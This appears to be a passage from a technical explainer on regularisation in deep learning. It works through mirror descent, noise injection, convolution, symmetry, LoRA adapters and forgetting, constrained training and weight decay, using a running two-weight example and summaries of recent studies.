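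The four potentials also differed in accuracy on new images. From all eight starts, q = 10 gave the highest test accuracy and q just above 1 the lowest, with ordinary gradient descent in between. Azizan and colleagues found this surprising because many researchers expected sparse weights to generalise better and designers had tuned such architectures for gradient descent. Since the network and loss were the same and every run fitted the training set perfectly, the difference must come from the optimiser. The experiment is good evidence for premise 3 and a reason for caution about premise 4, since the most intuitively appealing regulariser did worst. However, the result comes from one architecture and one data set in 2019, and on the easier MNIST set of handwritten digits all four potentials reached around 99% or more.

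### Explicit penalties by the same route

Fitting every example exactly is a bad idea when some labels are wrong. *Explicit Regularization via Regularizer Mirror Descent*, by Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2022), therefore uses mirror descent to minimise a penalised loss. The method gives each training example an extra number that can absorb its error. In the running example the enlarged model is

w1 + 2·w2 + z = 5,

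with the potential (w1² + w2²)/2 + z²/(2λ). For λ = 5, the exact fit with the lowest potential is w = (0.5, 1) and z = 2.5, which is the ridge solution together with its error. An underfitted solution of the small problem is thus an exact, minimum-potential solution of a larger one, and the convergence results for mirror descent carry over. For weight decay in neural networks, by contrast, there is usually no guarantee that training reaches the lowest point of the penalised loss.

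They tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after giving random labels to a share of the training images. The last column shows the best result over a range of penalty strengths.

| Training images with random labels | Test accuracy, no explicit penalty | Test accuracy, regularizer mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| 25% | 80% | 87% |
| 40% | 70% | 81.5% |

With clean labels, plain stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each step's gradient from a few examples) did best. The penalty's benefit grew with the corruption, as expected if the penalty prevents the network from memorising wrong labels. At 40% corruption, the best network fitted only 64% of its training labels. Choosing the penalty strength by test accuracy slightly overstates the method's performance, though at 25% corruption test accuracy stayed around 85% across the whole range of strengths.

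The comparison with weight decay is less convincing. Weight decay's best accuracy was 80% at both 10% and 25% corruption, and at 10% this was well below the 87.5% reached with no penalty. A full search over strengths should at least have matched that figure, since a vanishing weight decay is the same as no penalty. The shortfall suggests a problem with the tuning rather than a weakness of squared penalties. *Explicit Regularization for Overparameterized Models* (Huang, 2023), a thesis that Azizan supervised, also found that mirror descent gave more consistent results than weight decay, although both are designed for the same objective.

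### Noise and transformed copies of the data

Adding random noise to the inputs during training has the effect of a penalty. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs each input in the running example, the average squared error is

(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² + σ²·(w1² + w2²),

which is ridge regression with λ = σ². Large weights amplify the noise, so training reduces them.

Adding noise to the weights does not favour any solution in this model, because it adds the same constant, 5σ², to the average error at every setting. It does favour some solutions if we write each weight as a difference of two squares, w = u² − v², and add the noise to u and v. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, showed that the noise then acts as an absolute-value penalty, with each weight's penalty scaled by the mean square of its input. For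 the input (1, 2) the penalty is proportional to |w1| + 4·|w2|. The exact fit with the smallest penalty is (5, 0), whereas the ordinary lasso gives (0, 2.5). A regulariser can therefore easily favour a solution its designer did not intend, although here scaling the inputs to the same size makes the two agree.

Orvieto and colleagues found that weight noise in a two-layer linear network penalises the sum of the singular values of the combined weight matrix, and so favours matrices of low rank. The method fails in wide networks because the noise in one layer multiplies the noise in the next, which adds a term proportional to the width that overwhelms the useful signal. In a small test, training reached the minimum of the regularised loss with 50 hidden units but not with 300.

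Adding noise to one randomly chosen layer at each step solved this. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raised test accuracy by 0.3 percentage points over a baseline of about 94.4%, averaged over three runs. Adding noise to all layers at once reduced accuracy unless the noise was very weak. The gain is small, and the failure in wide networks matters more for the general argument, because it means a regulariser that works in a small model may need redesigning before the model can be made larger without harm.

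Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as mirror images of photographs, with their labels unchanged. Suppose we know that swapping the two inputs in the running example leaves the output the same. The copy (2, 1) with output 5 adds the equation 2·w1 + w2 = 5, and the only weights that fit both examples are (1.67, 1.67). A penalty on the squared difference between the predictions for the original and the copy gives the same weights at any strength, since they make both the error and the penalty zero. When the data contradict the symmetry, the strength controls how far the model can depart from it.

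*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) tested such a penalty on a transformer with 1.26 million weights that distinguishes the sprays of particles produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. The penalty compared the network's outputs for a spray and for the same spray as a moving observer would measure it. Accuracy on familiar particles was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without. On Z bosons, which were absent from training, it was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without, but runs with the penalty varied by about as much as this gap. The clearest difference was in the loss around the solution, whose steepest curvature with the penalty was only 8% of its value without, though this figure compares a single network of each kind. The penalty clearly selected a different solution, although test error on familiar particles was almost the same.

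### Estimating the penalty hidden in a training procedure

Modern training combines many of these effects, and we can't derive their combined penalty from theory. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate it from the trained weights. They treat the weights as the minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, so the gradient of the penalty is the negative of the gradient of the loss.

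Suppose training in the running example stops at (0.5, 1), where the gradient of half the squared error is (−2.5, −5). The penalty (λ/2)·(w1² + w2²) has the gradient λ·(0.5, 1), which cancels the loss gradient exactly when λ = 5. An absolute-value penalty has the gradient λ·(1, 1), which can't cancel the loss gradient exactly, but its best fit still accounts for 90% of the loss gradient's squared length. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that a candidate penalty is the right one.

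Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on deep networks they had trained with mixtures of squared and absolute-value penalties, at 36 combinations of strengths. It recovered intermediate strengths accurately. Very weak penalties had too little effect to be recovered well, and strong ones pushed most weights close to zero, where the study's smoothed absolute-value penalty is indistinguishable from a squared one.

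For early stopping in a linear model with ten weights, the theory predicts a penalty with 55 separate coefficients. One trained model gives only ten equations for them, but combining ten models trained on different data recovered all 55. A simplified penalty with ten coefficients, estimated from a single model, did not match the theory, yet retraining with it gave exactly the early-stopped weights. Different penalties can therefore select the same solution on one data set.

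They also recovered the effect of taking finite steps. Barrett and Dherin showed that gradient descent with step size η approximately follows the smooth downhill path of the loss plus η/4 times the squared length of its gradient. Estimates made by comparing actual steps with the smooth path agreed with that coefficient. In the running example this penalty is zero at every exact fit, so it affects the route but doesn't rank the points on the line.

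Dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, was the main failure. For linear models, theory describes it as a squared penalty that adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a single squared penalty to networks trained with dropout on MNIST, and it explained only a small part of the gradient. They then retrained ten of the networks from the same initial weights, with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the fitted penalty and 97.86% with neither, so the fitted penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit.

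A more basic limit of the version that uses only the final weights is that it can measure how much fit a training procedure gives up, but can't detect the preference that led the procedure to one exact fit over another. In the running example, gradient descent from zero picks (1, 2) out of infinitely many exact fits. The loss gradient there is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too, as it is at (4.2, 0.4).

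## Regularising the model: size, shared weights, symmetry and low rank

Model-level regularisation removes functions from the set the model can represent, so the model cannot learn them however much data it has. In the two-weight model, forcing both weights to equal a single number w leaves only one exact fit to the single observation, w = 5/3. Every optimiser that reaches zero error therefore finds the same weights from any starting point.

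Suppose a second observation arrives, x = (1, 0) with y = 1. The unrestricted model fits both observations exactly with the weights (1, 2). The restricted model predicts 3w and w, so its total squared error is

(3w − 5)² + (w − 1)².

The best shared weight is 1.6, which predicts 4.8 and 1.6 and leaves a squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. More data cannot remove this error, because each new example adds a squared error, which is never negative. This is called approximation error, and it results from a wrong restriction.

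A wrong restriction can still improve predictions when data are scarce. Suppose the right weights are (1, 2) and the designer has n observations at each of the two inputs, with a noise variance of 4. Summed over the two inputs, the expected squared error against the noiseless outputs is 8/n for the unrestricted model and 0.40 + 4/n for the restricted one. With five observations at each input, the restricted model is better (1.2 against 1.6). The errors are equal at ten observations per input, and at a hundred the restricted model's error is more than five times as large.

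If the correct weights are equal, the 0.40 disappears and the restricted model needs only half as many examples for the same accuracy. The restricted model also makes the same prediction for (a, b) and (b, a), even when these inputs are very unlike the training data. Theory is little help in deciding whether a restriction is right. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems control estimation error, while keeping approximation error low depends on the designer's knowledge of the domain.

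### Smaller networks and bottlenecks

The simplest restriction is to remove parameters. Deleting w2 leaves only models that ignore the second input. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) shows exactly what removing a layer can do for one kind of network, in which each unit combines two neighbouring values and each layer halves the length of the signal. With 1,024 inputs and nine layers, no unit depends on more than 512 inputs, so the output can only be a function of the first half plus a function of the second half. No such sum equals the product of input 1 and input 513, and the paper proves that the error in approximating this product is at least 1/8 for some inputs between 0 and 1, however wide the layers are. With a tenth layer and enough units, the network can approximate any continuous function.

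A bottleneck is a narrow layer that everything must pass through. If 3,072 input values feed into ten units, any two examples that produce the same ten values there get the same output, whatever the later layers do. In a linear network, this bottleneck limits the rank of the combined weight matrix to ten, so the output can vary in at most ten independent directions.

### Local connections and shared weights

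A convolutional layer for images combines two restrictions. Each output depends only on a small patch of the image (locality), and the layer applies the same weights to every patch (weight sharing). For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and a layer that computes ten outputs at each pixel has 10,240 outputs. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each output depends on 27 input values. The table ignores the edges of the image and the constant that layers usually add to each output.

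| Layer | Inputs per output | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 31,457,280 |
| Local, without sharing | 27 | 276,480 |
| Convolutional | 27 | 270 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and sharing divides it by another 1,024.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives a simple task that shows why sharing weights reduces the number of training examples needed. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1 and is also the label. When a fully connected network starts from the usual random weights and trains by plain gradient descent, its prediction for a new input depends only on that input's inner products with the training inputs. If the nonzero position never came up in training, these inner products are all zero whether the label is 1 or −1, so the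 network does no better than chance. With d = 1,000 and 500 training examples, at least half the positions never come up in training, so the expected error is at least 25%. A model with one shared weight, which predicts the sign of w·(x1 + … + xd), makes no errors after a single example.

Li and colleagues' main theorem uses a harder task, in which the label depends on which half of the input has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, while a convolutional one needs a fixed number for any d. They stress that a wide enough fully connected network can represent everything the convolutional network can. The gap arises because ordinary training does not favour shared weights, so it depends on both the model and the estimator. For estimators that treat the input coordinates less evenly, such as Adam or an absolute-value penalty, they prove only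 a weaker lower bound of order d, on a different task.

Wang and Wu measured the effects of local connections and weight sharing separately, on a task they designed. Fully connected networks need on the order of d² examples, locally connected networks without weight sharing need about d, and convolutional networks need at most about (log d)². For d = 1,000, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, these come to about a million, a thousand and a hundred examples.

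### Building in a symmetry

A convolutional layer is translation equivariant, meaning that if the input image shifts, the layer's outputs shift by the same amount. In general, a function f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), and invariant if f(g(x)) = f(x). An image classifier should usually be invariant to translation, since moving a dog within the picture doesn't change its label. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, explains that convolutional networks become invariant by pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs until no information about position is left.

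Designers can build in other symmetries by averaging a model's output over all the transformed versions of its input. In the running example, averaging w1·x1 + w2·x2 with its swapped version w1·x2 + w2·x1 gives

((w1 + w2)/2)·(x1 + x2),

which is the model with equal weights again. The complete set of transformations is called a group. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, cites theory that predicts a saving in examples of about the size of the group, which is two for the swap, as in the calculation above. For larger groups the full saving can be slow to appear. If the order of ten inputs makes no difference, the group has over 3.6 million members, and *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that this number is the best possible saving, but that learners approach it slowly as data accumulate.

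Building in the wrong symmetry makes some distinctions impossible. A digit classifier invariant to half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9 when the 9 has the shape of an upside-down 6. In Adly's exploratory experiment, averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than using no symmetry.

### One parameter with infinite capacity

The weight counts for the convolutional layer suggest that a model with fewer parameters is more restricted, but the curves sin(αx), with one parameter and infinite VC dimension, are a counterexample. Take the rule that predicts + if sin(αx) is positive and − otherwise. Suppose the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have the labels −, + and −. Setting α = 1011π fits them:

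| Input x | αx | Equivalent angle | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | 1.1π | − |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 0.11π | + |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1.011π | − |

The tens, hundreds and thousands digits of 1011 encode the labels, with 1 for a − and 0 for a +, and the last digit is always 1. Changing the first three digits gives the other seven labellings, and each further input (0.0001 and so on) needs one more digit. The family can therefore label arbitrarily many inputs in every possible way. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) shows that with a second parameter c for the height of the wave, c·sin(ωx) can approximate any numerical outputs on any finite set of inputs with no whole-number relation between them.

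The capacity comes from the precision of α. If a computer stores α in b bits, there are at most 2^b functions, which is too few to label more than b inputs in every possible way. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) uses the same trick in networks that classify graphs, where one parameter of roughly b bits can label b graphs in every possible way. When the frequency must be a whole number between 1 and N, *Coresets for Data Discretization and Sine Wave Fitting* (2022) bounds the capacity for n data points by about log(nN).

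The family can't fit every labelling, even though its capacity is infinite. No value of α gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, − and +. The first three labels require α to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and sin(4α) is then negative. A designer has to look at the functions themselves to know what a restriction excludes.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each weight matrix W and trains an adapter, which adds a product of two thin matrices:

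new W = W + s·B·A.

A has r rows, B has r columns, and s is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank r = 16 adjusts 16·(4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

The adapter limits the change to the matrix to rank r at most. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and the new task needs both doubled. That change has rank 2, so a rank-1 adapter can double either number but not both. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning makes have low rank anyway. If so, the limit excludes little that the task needs.

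For typical fine-tuning tasks the evidence mostly supports this. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four customer data sets at the AI company Baseten. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of its improvement while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. In a separate test on two of the models, raising the rank above 64 brought no further gain, so the missing 2% need not be approximation error. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* likewise found that LoRA fell behind when each training step used a large batch of examples and that a higher rank did not help, which it attributes to the way a product of two matrices trains.

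*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter's memory is finite and that a higher rank raises the limit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the limit with random sequences, as Morris and colleagues had done for whole models. On a small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Parameter count was again a poor guide to capacity. Two adapters had about 37,000 parameters each, but the one on the attention layers, which combine information across positions in the text, stored 2.0 bits per parameter, while the one on the layers that process each position separately stored 3.1.

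These figures help explain why rank 1 is enough for some kinds of training. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. One of its runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each reward supplies one bit, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model in that run has 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold nearly twenty times as much information as the run supplied.

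### Learning and forgetting

Fine-tuning often damages abilities the model already had, which is called forgetting. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are not guaranteed to reduce forgetting, although many practitioners expect them to. They limit the rank of the change to the weights but not its size, and a large enough change of rank 1 can ruin a model. Whether LoRA reduces forgetting therefore depends on which of the permitted changes training finds.

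In some comparisons LoRA forgets far less than full fine-tuning, but this advantage can disappear when both methods learn the same amount. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But final accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so the LoRA model had less to forget. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), each method taught a model 168 new answers on a general knowledge test. The model lost 188 old answers with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions it lost slightly more with LoRA, 286 against 264.

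Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method uses the rate at which it learns the new task best. But when they also tried other rates and saved models at several points in training, they found, for every LoRA model, a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held for GPT-2 and for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as long as fine-tuning used the same optimiser as the original training. In these experiments, smaller steps, an estimator-level measure, made the low-rank restriction unnecessary. Higher ranks also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low rank were protecting the model.

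The restriction seems more useful when the optimiser would otherwise move the weights a long way. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used Muon, a newer optimiser, to fine-tune a model pretrained with Adam. Without adapters, the model learned less and forgot more with Muon than with Adam. On mathematics and code, Muon also moved the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their original directions as Adam did. Adding low-rank adapters reduced the forgetting with Muon. This benefit may not last when a model is fine-tuned on several tasks in turn. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA led to less forgetting after one task but more after a sequence of tasks, because each round added prominent new directions to the weight matrices. The BERT experiment also used a sequence of tasks and found the opposite, so the number of tasks can't fully explain the difference.

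Orthogonal fine-tuning is aimed directly at forgetting, but it did no better than LoRA at limiting it. The method allows only rotations of the weight matrices, which preserve their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared it with LoRA and four other methods, tuning the learning rate for each, and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. LoRA also hardly changed the singular values, which accounted for only 3% to 4% of the movement of the weights in a Llama model, so orthogonal fine-tuning prevents a change that training barely makes anyway.

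Designers can also combine a restriction with a penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) trains LoRA with a regulariser computed from data that represent the model's earlier abilities. This improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting, and including more of the earlier data sets reduced forgetting further.

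## When the two kinds of regularisation are equivalent and when they differ

A penalty can sometimes lead to exactly the same solution as a restriction on the model. In the two-weight model with the observation w1 + 2·w2 = 5, suppose we allow only weights with w1² + w2² ≤ 1.25. This restriction is model-level, because it removes every function with larger weights. The best remaining fit is (0.5, 1), which is also the ridge solution with λ = 5. For any limit s below 5, the ridge penalty with

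λ = √(125/s) − 5

gives the same weights as the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien state the general result in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. If the loss and the limited quantity are both convex (bowl-shaped, so that any point with zero slope is a lowest point), the constrained solution also minimises the loss plus λ times the limited quantity. Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the loss would fall if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. In the example, raising the limit from 1.25 to 1.26 lowers the squared error by about 0.05, which is 5 times the increase in the limit, so λ is about 5.

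The match holds for one data set at a time. With a hundred copies of the observation, the limit still gives (0.5, 1), but the penalty with λ = 5 now competes with a hundred times as much error and gives (0.99, 1.98). (A penalty added to the average error instead of the total would not fade in this way.)

Shared weights are harder to imitate with a penalty. With the second observation from the previous section, x = (1, 0) and y = 1, the best shared weight was 1.6. Under a squared penalty λ·(w1 − w2)², both weights approach 1.6 as λ grows, but they are never exactly equal. At λ = 10 they are (1.577, 1.615), so the predictions at (100, 0) and (0, 100) are 157.7 and 161.5, where shared weights would give 160 for both. An absolute-value penalty κ·|w1 − w2| makes the weights exactly equal once κ reaches 0.8, but with a hundred copies of both observations κ would have to reach 80. With κ fixed,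 more data can therefore make the weights differ, which is useful if they should differ but a problem if the designer was relying on their being equal.

### A constraint that no fixed penalty coefficient reproduces

The equivalence can fail completely when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example from Degrave and Korshunova that minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε, or π/6 when ε = 0.5. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x for some fixed c.

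| x | Total with c = 0.5 | Total with c = 0.58 | Total with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 (the right answer) | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.87 |
| π/2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 |

The total is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but the cosine is the worst possible. Setting c to the Lagrange multiplier, 0.58, makes the slope zero at π/6, but that point is the maximum of the total.

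A fixed weighted sum can generally reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. To find out whether the curve is non-convex near the limit, a designer would have to solve the constrained problem first.

The weighted sum in this example fails because it penalises all of sin x and leaves out the limit of 0.5. A penalty on the excess alone, k·max(0, sin x − 0.5), finds π/6 for any k of 1.74 or more. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism and count them as constrained methods.

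### Letting the penalty strength adapt

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constrained methods for requirements that are not negotiable, and illustrate them with the Lagrangian approach. It alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the multiplier: new λ = max(0, λ + η·(g − ε)), where g is the current value of the limited quantity.
2. Take a gradient step on the loss plus λ·g.

The multiplier λ rises while the model violates the limit and falls while the model is within it. Setting η = 0 keeps λ constant, which gives a fixed penalty. On the cosine problem, the method without damping oscillates or stops at an endpoint, because the total curves downwards for every λ. It needs damping, which makes λ respond to how fast the violation is changing as well as to its size. With enough damping, the method found arcsin ε at every limit tested.

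Their main tuning experiment used a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each class, and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried the same 20 values as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the Lagrange multiplier. No penalty coefficient came within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest gave between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The Lagrangian approach hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. With those step sizes it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target.

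The contrast is partly due to the coarse grid. Successful Lagrangian runs ended with a multiplier of 1.83, between the neighbouring grid coefficients of 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might succeed. But they argue that a wide range of step sizes works, while at best a narrow range of coefficients does.

A second experiment trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most half its weights. Finding a suitable penalty coefficient took seven training runs. The runs that removed more weights than required did little visible harm, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% even with only a quarter of the weights left. The Lagrangian approach added 5.2% to the time of a run in the first task and 1.6% in the second, so it saves time overall if it avoids even one retraining.

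A penalty is more natural than a constraint when the quantity being controlled reflects a preference with no clear threshold. Constrained training can also oscillate or diverge, and damping adds its own settings to choose. The most important limit is that a model that meets a requirement on its training data may violate it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness.

This last concession shows that a constraint need not be model-level. The Lagrangian approach is meant to enforce a hard limit, but it is estimator-level because the classifier with the 70% requirement can still represent every function it could before. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly instead, for example through the architecture, when its structure allows.

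### How the parameterisation changes a penalty

The formula of a penalty doesn't determine which functions it favours, because that also depends on how the weights produce the function. Write each weight in the running example as a product, w = u·v, and penalise u² + v². The model class stays the same, since every number is a product of two others. But (|u| − |v|)² is never negative, so

u² + v² ≥ 2·|u·v| = 2·|w|,

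with equality when u and v have the same magnitude. As *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) explains, a squared penalty on the factors therefore amounts to an absolute-value penalty on their product. The favoured exact fit moves from (1, 2), the ridge limit, to (0, 2.5), the lasso limit. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) turned this into an algorithm. With u fixed, finding the best v is a ridge regression, and the reverse is also true. Alternating between the two leads to a lasso solution, because every local minimum of the factorised problem gives one.

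Using more factors strengthens the effect. For K factors with product w, the smallest sum of squares is K·|w|^(2/K). *Same Root Different Leaves* (2022), a paper on economic panel data, uses this general formula, and the table applies it to three exact fits.

| Factors per weight | Penalty at (1, 2) | Penalty at (0, 2.5) | Penalty at (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
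| 4 | 9.66 | 6.32 | 8.94 |

With four factors, the penalty is no longer convex, and it is lower at (5, 0) than at (1, 2). Any small move away from (5, 0) along the line of exact fits raises the penalty, so training can settle there even though the penalty is lower still at (0, 2.5). With two factors, training can't settle at (5, 0), because the penalty falls all the way along the line to (0, 2.5).

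### Weight decay as a preference for low rank

Matrices behave in the same way. If a layer's weight matrix is a product, W = A·Bᵀ, half the sum of the squared entries of A and B is at least the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) illustrate the effect in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. Suppose a linear network is trained to reproduce a matrix with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 by minimising half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 0.5. If the network is a single matrix, the penalty divides every singular value by 1.5, and the rank stays at five. If it is a product of two matrices, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each singular value and sets those below 0.5 to zero, which leaves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and a rank of three. The rank here depends on the data and on λ, whereas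 a low-rank adapter fixes the maximum rank in advance.

Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima of the two penalised problems correspond, within the rank that the factors allow. They also showed that the two penalties become equal exponentially fast during training, in the limit of very small steps and as long as the weights stay bounded. The case where the factors are single numbers u and v shows why. The loss depends only on u·v, so its gradient changes u² and v² by the same amount and doesn't affect their difference. The penalty shrinks both squares, so the difference decays at the rate 2λ. The preference for low rank therefore takes effect early, before training converges.

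This matters for language models because attention layers contain two such products, one of the key and query matrices and one of the value and projection matrices. Developers commonly apply weight decay to these matrices without intending to favour low rank. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay substantially reduced the rank of both products. This could harm language models' performance, and using a separate decay strength for the attention layers helped.

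*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found a weaker effect. With the default decay, the matrices stayed close to full rank. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the key-query product, but the value-projection product stayed near full rank even at a decay of 1.0. The paper suggests that the lower rank may be why models trained with more decay adapt better to later training, so it's unclear whether the hidden preference for low rank is a defect.

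### Depth without a larger model class

A linear network with several layers computes a product of matrices. If no layer is narrower than the input and output, the product can be any matrix, so depth adds nothing to the model class. It still changes what gradient descent finds. The formula given by Dan Zhao (2023) in *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* shows how. With N layers, a singular value σ changes at a speed proportional to

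N·σ^(2(N−1)/N).

With one layer, the speed at which a singular value changes doesn't depend on its size. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 for the same loss gradient, and with three layers, about 460 times more slowly. If the weights start small, a few singular values therefore grow large while the rest have hardly changed, so the result has low rank.

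Zhao tested this on matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. The true matrix was 100 by 100 with rank 5. Plain gradient descent recovered the correct rank with low test error only when the network had more than two layers. Zhao then added a penalty equal to the nuclear norm divided by the square root of the sum of squared entries. A single matrix trained with this penalty matched or beat the deep networks, but only with Adam and, to some extent, its close variants. A designer can thus use an explicit penalty in place of a preference built into the architecture, but the penalty may work with one optimiser and fail with another.

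A preference of this kind can also be fragile. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, tried to recover a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements. They used gradient descent with occasional random nudges, which help it leave points where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The method found the right matrix when the model was limited to rank 3, but failed when the model allowed rank 4, because the nudges pushed the solution into the spare dimension. Much smaller nudges, about the size of a computer's rounding error, restored the preference for low rank. The hard limit worked even with the larger nudges, but setting it required knowing the true rank.

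### Weight decay where the scale of the weights has no effect

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the layer before them to a standard size. Scaling the earlier layer's weights up or down then doesn't change the network's function, so the network can produce the same function with arbitrarily small weights. A penalty on the size of those weights therefore doesn't favour one function over another. The penalised loss also has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always reduces it further.

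Only the direction of the weights matters in such a layer, but weight decay still affects training by changing how far each step turns them. Doubling the length of the weights halves the gradient and also halves the angle through which a step of a given size turns them, so their direction changes a quarter as fast. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weights. Changing their length has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, every gradient step therefore makes them longer, which slows learning. Weight decay shortens them again. When the two effects balance, the weights turn by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, whatever the size of the gradient, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians.

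In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary image classifiers, whose output does depend somewhat on the scale of their weights. Combinations of η and λ with the same product had similar test errors. Another of their results shows that minimising the penalised loss can't be the whole explanation for weight decay's benefit. Several runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. The runs with a large initial learning rate did best.

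D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay keeps the training loss from falling to zero while the learning rate is high. Random variation between batches of examples then continues to disturb the weights, which favours networks whose outputs change little when their weights do. Their measurements agree with this account, but it remains a conjecture.

The benefit of weight decay needs a different explanation in language models trained on a single pass through their data, since they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and found almost no gap between training and test loss even without weight decay, yet decay still lowered the final training loss. They then trained without decay on a learning-rate schedule that copied the effective learning rate of the runs with decay, and the loss followed the same curve. (For Adam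 the effective rate is η/‖w‖, because Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient.) This worked only with 32-bit numbers. Training without decay diverged in the 16-bit format developers use to save memory, so decay also helps keep training stable.

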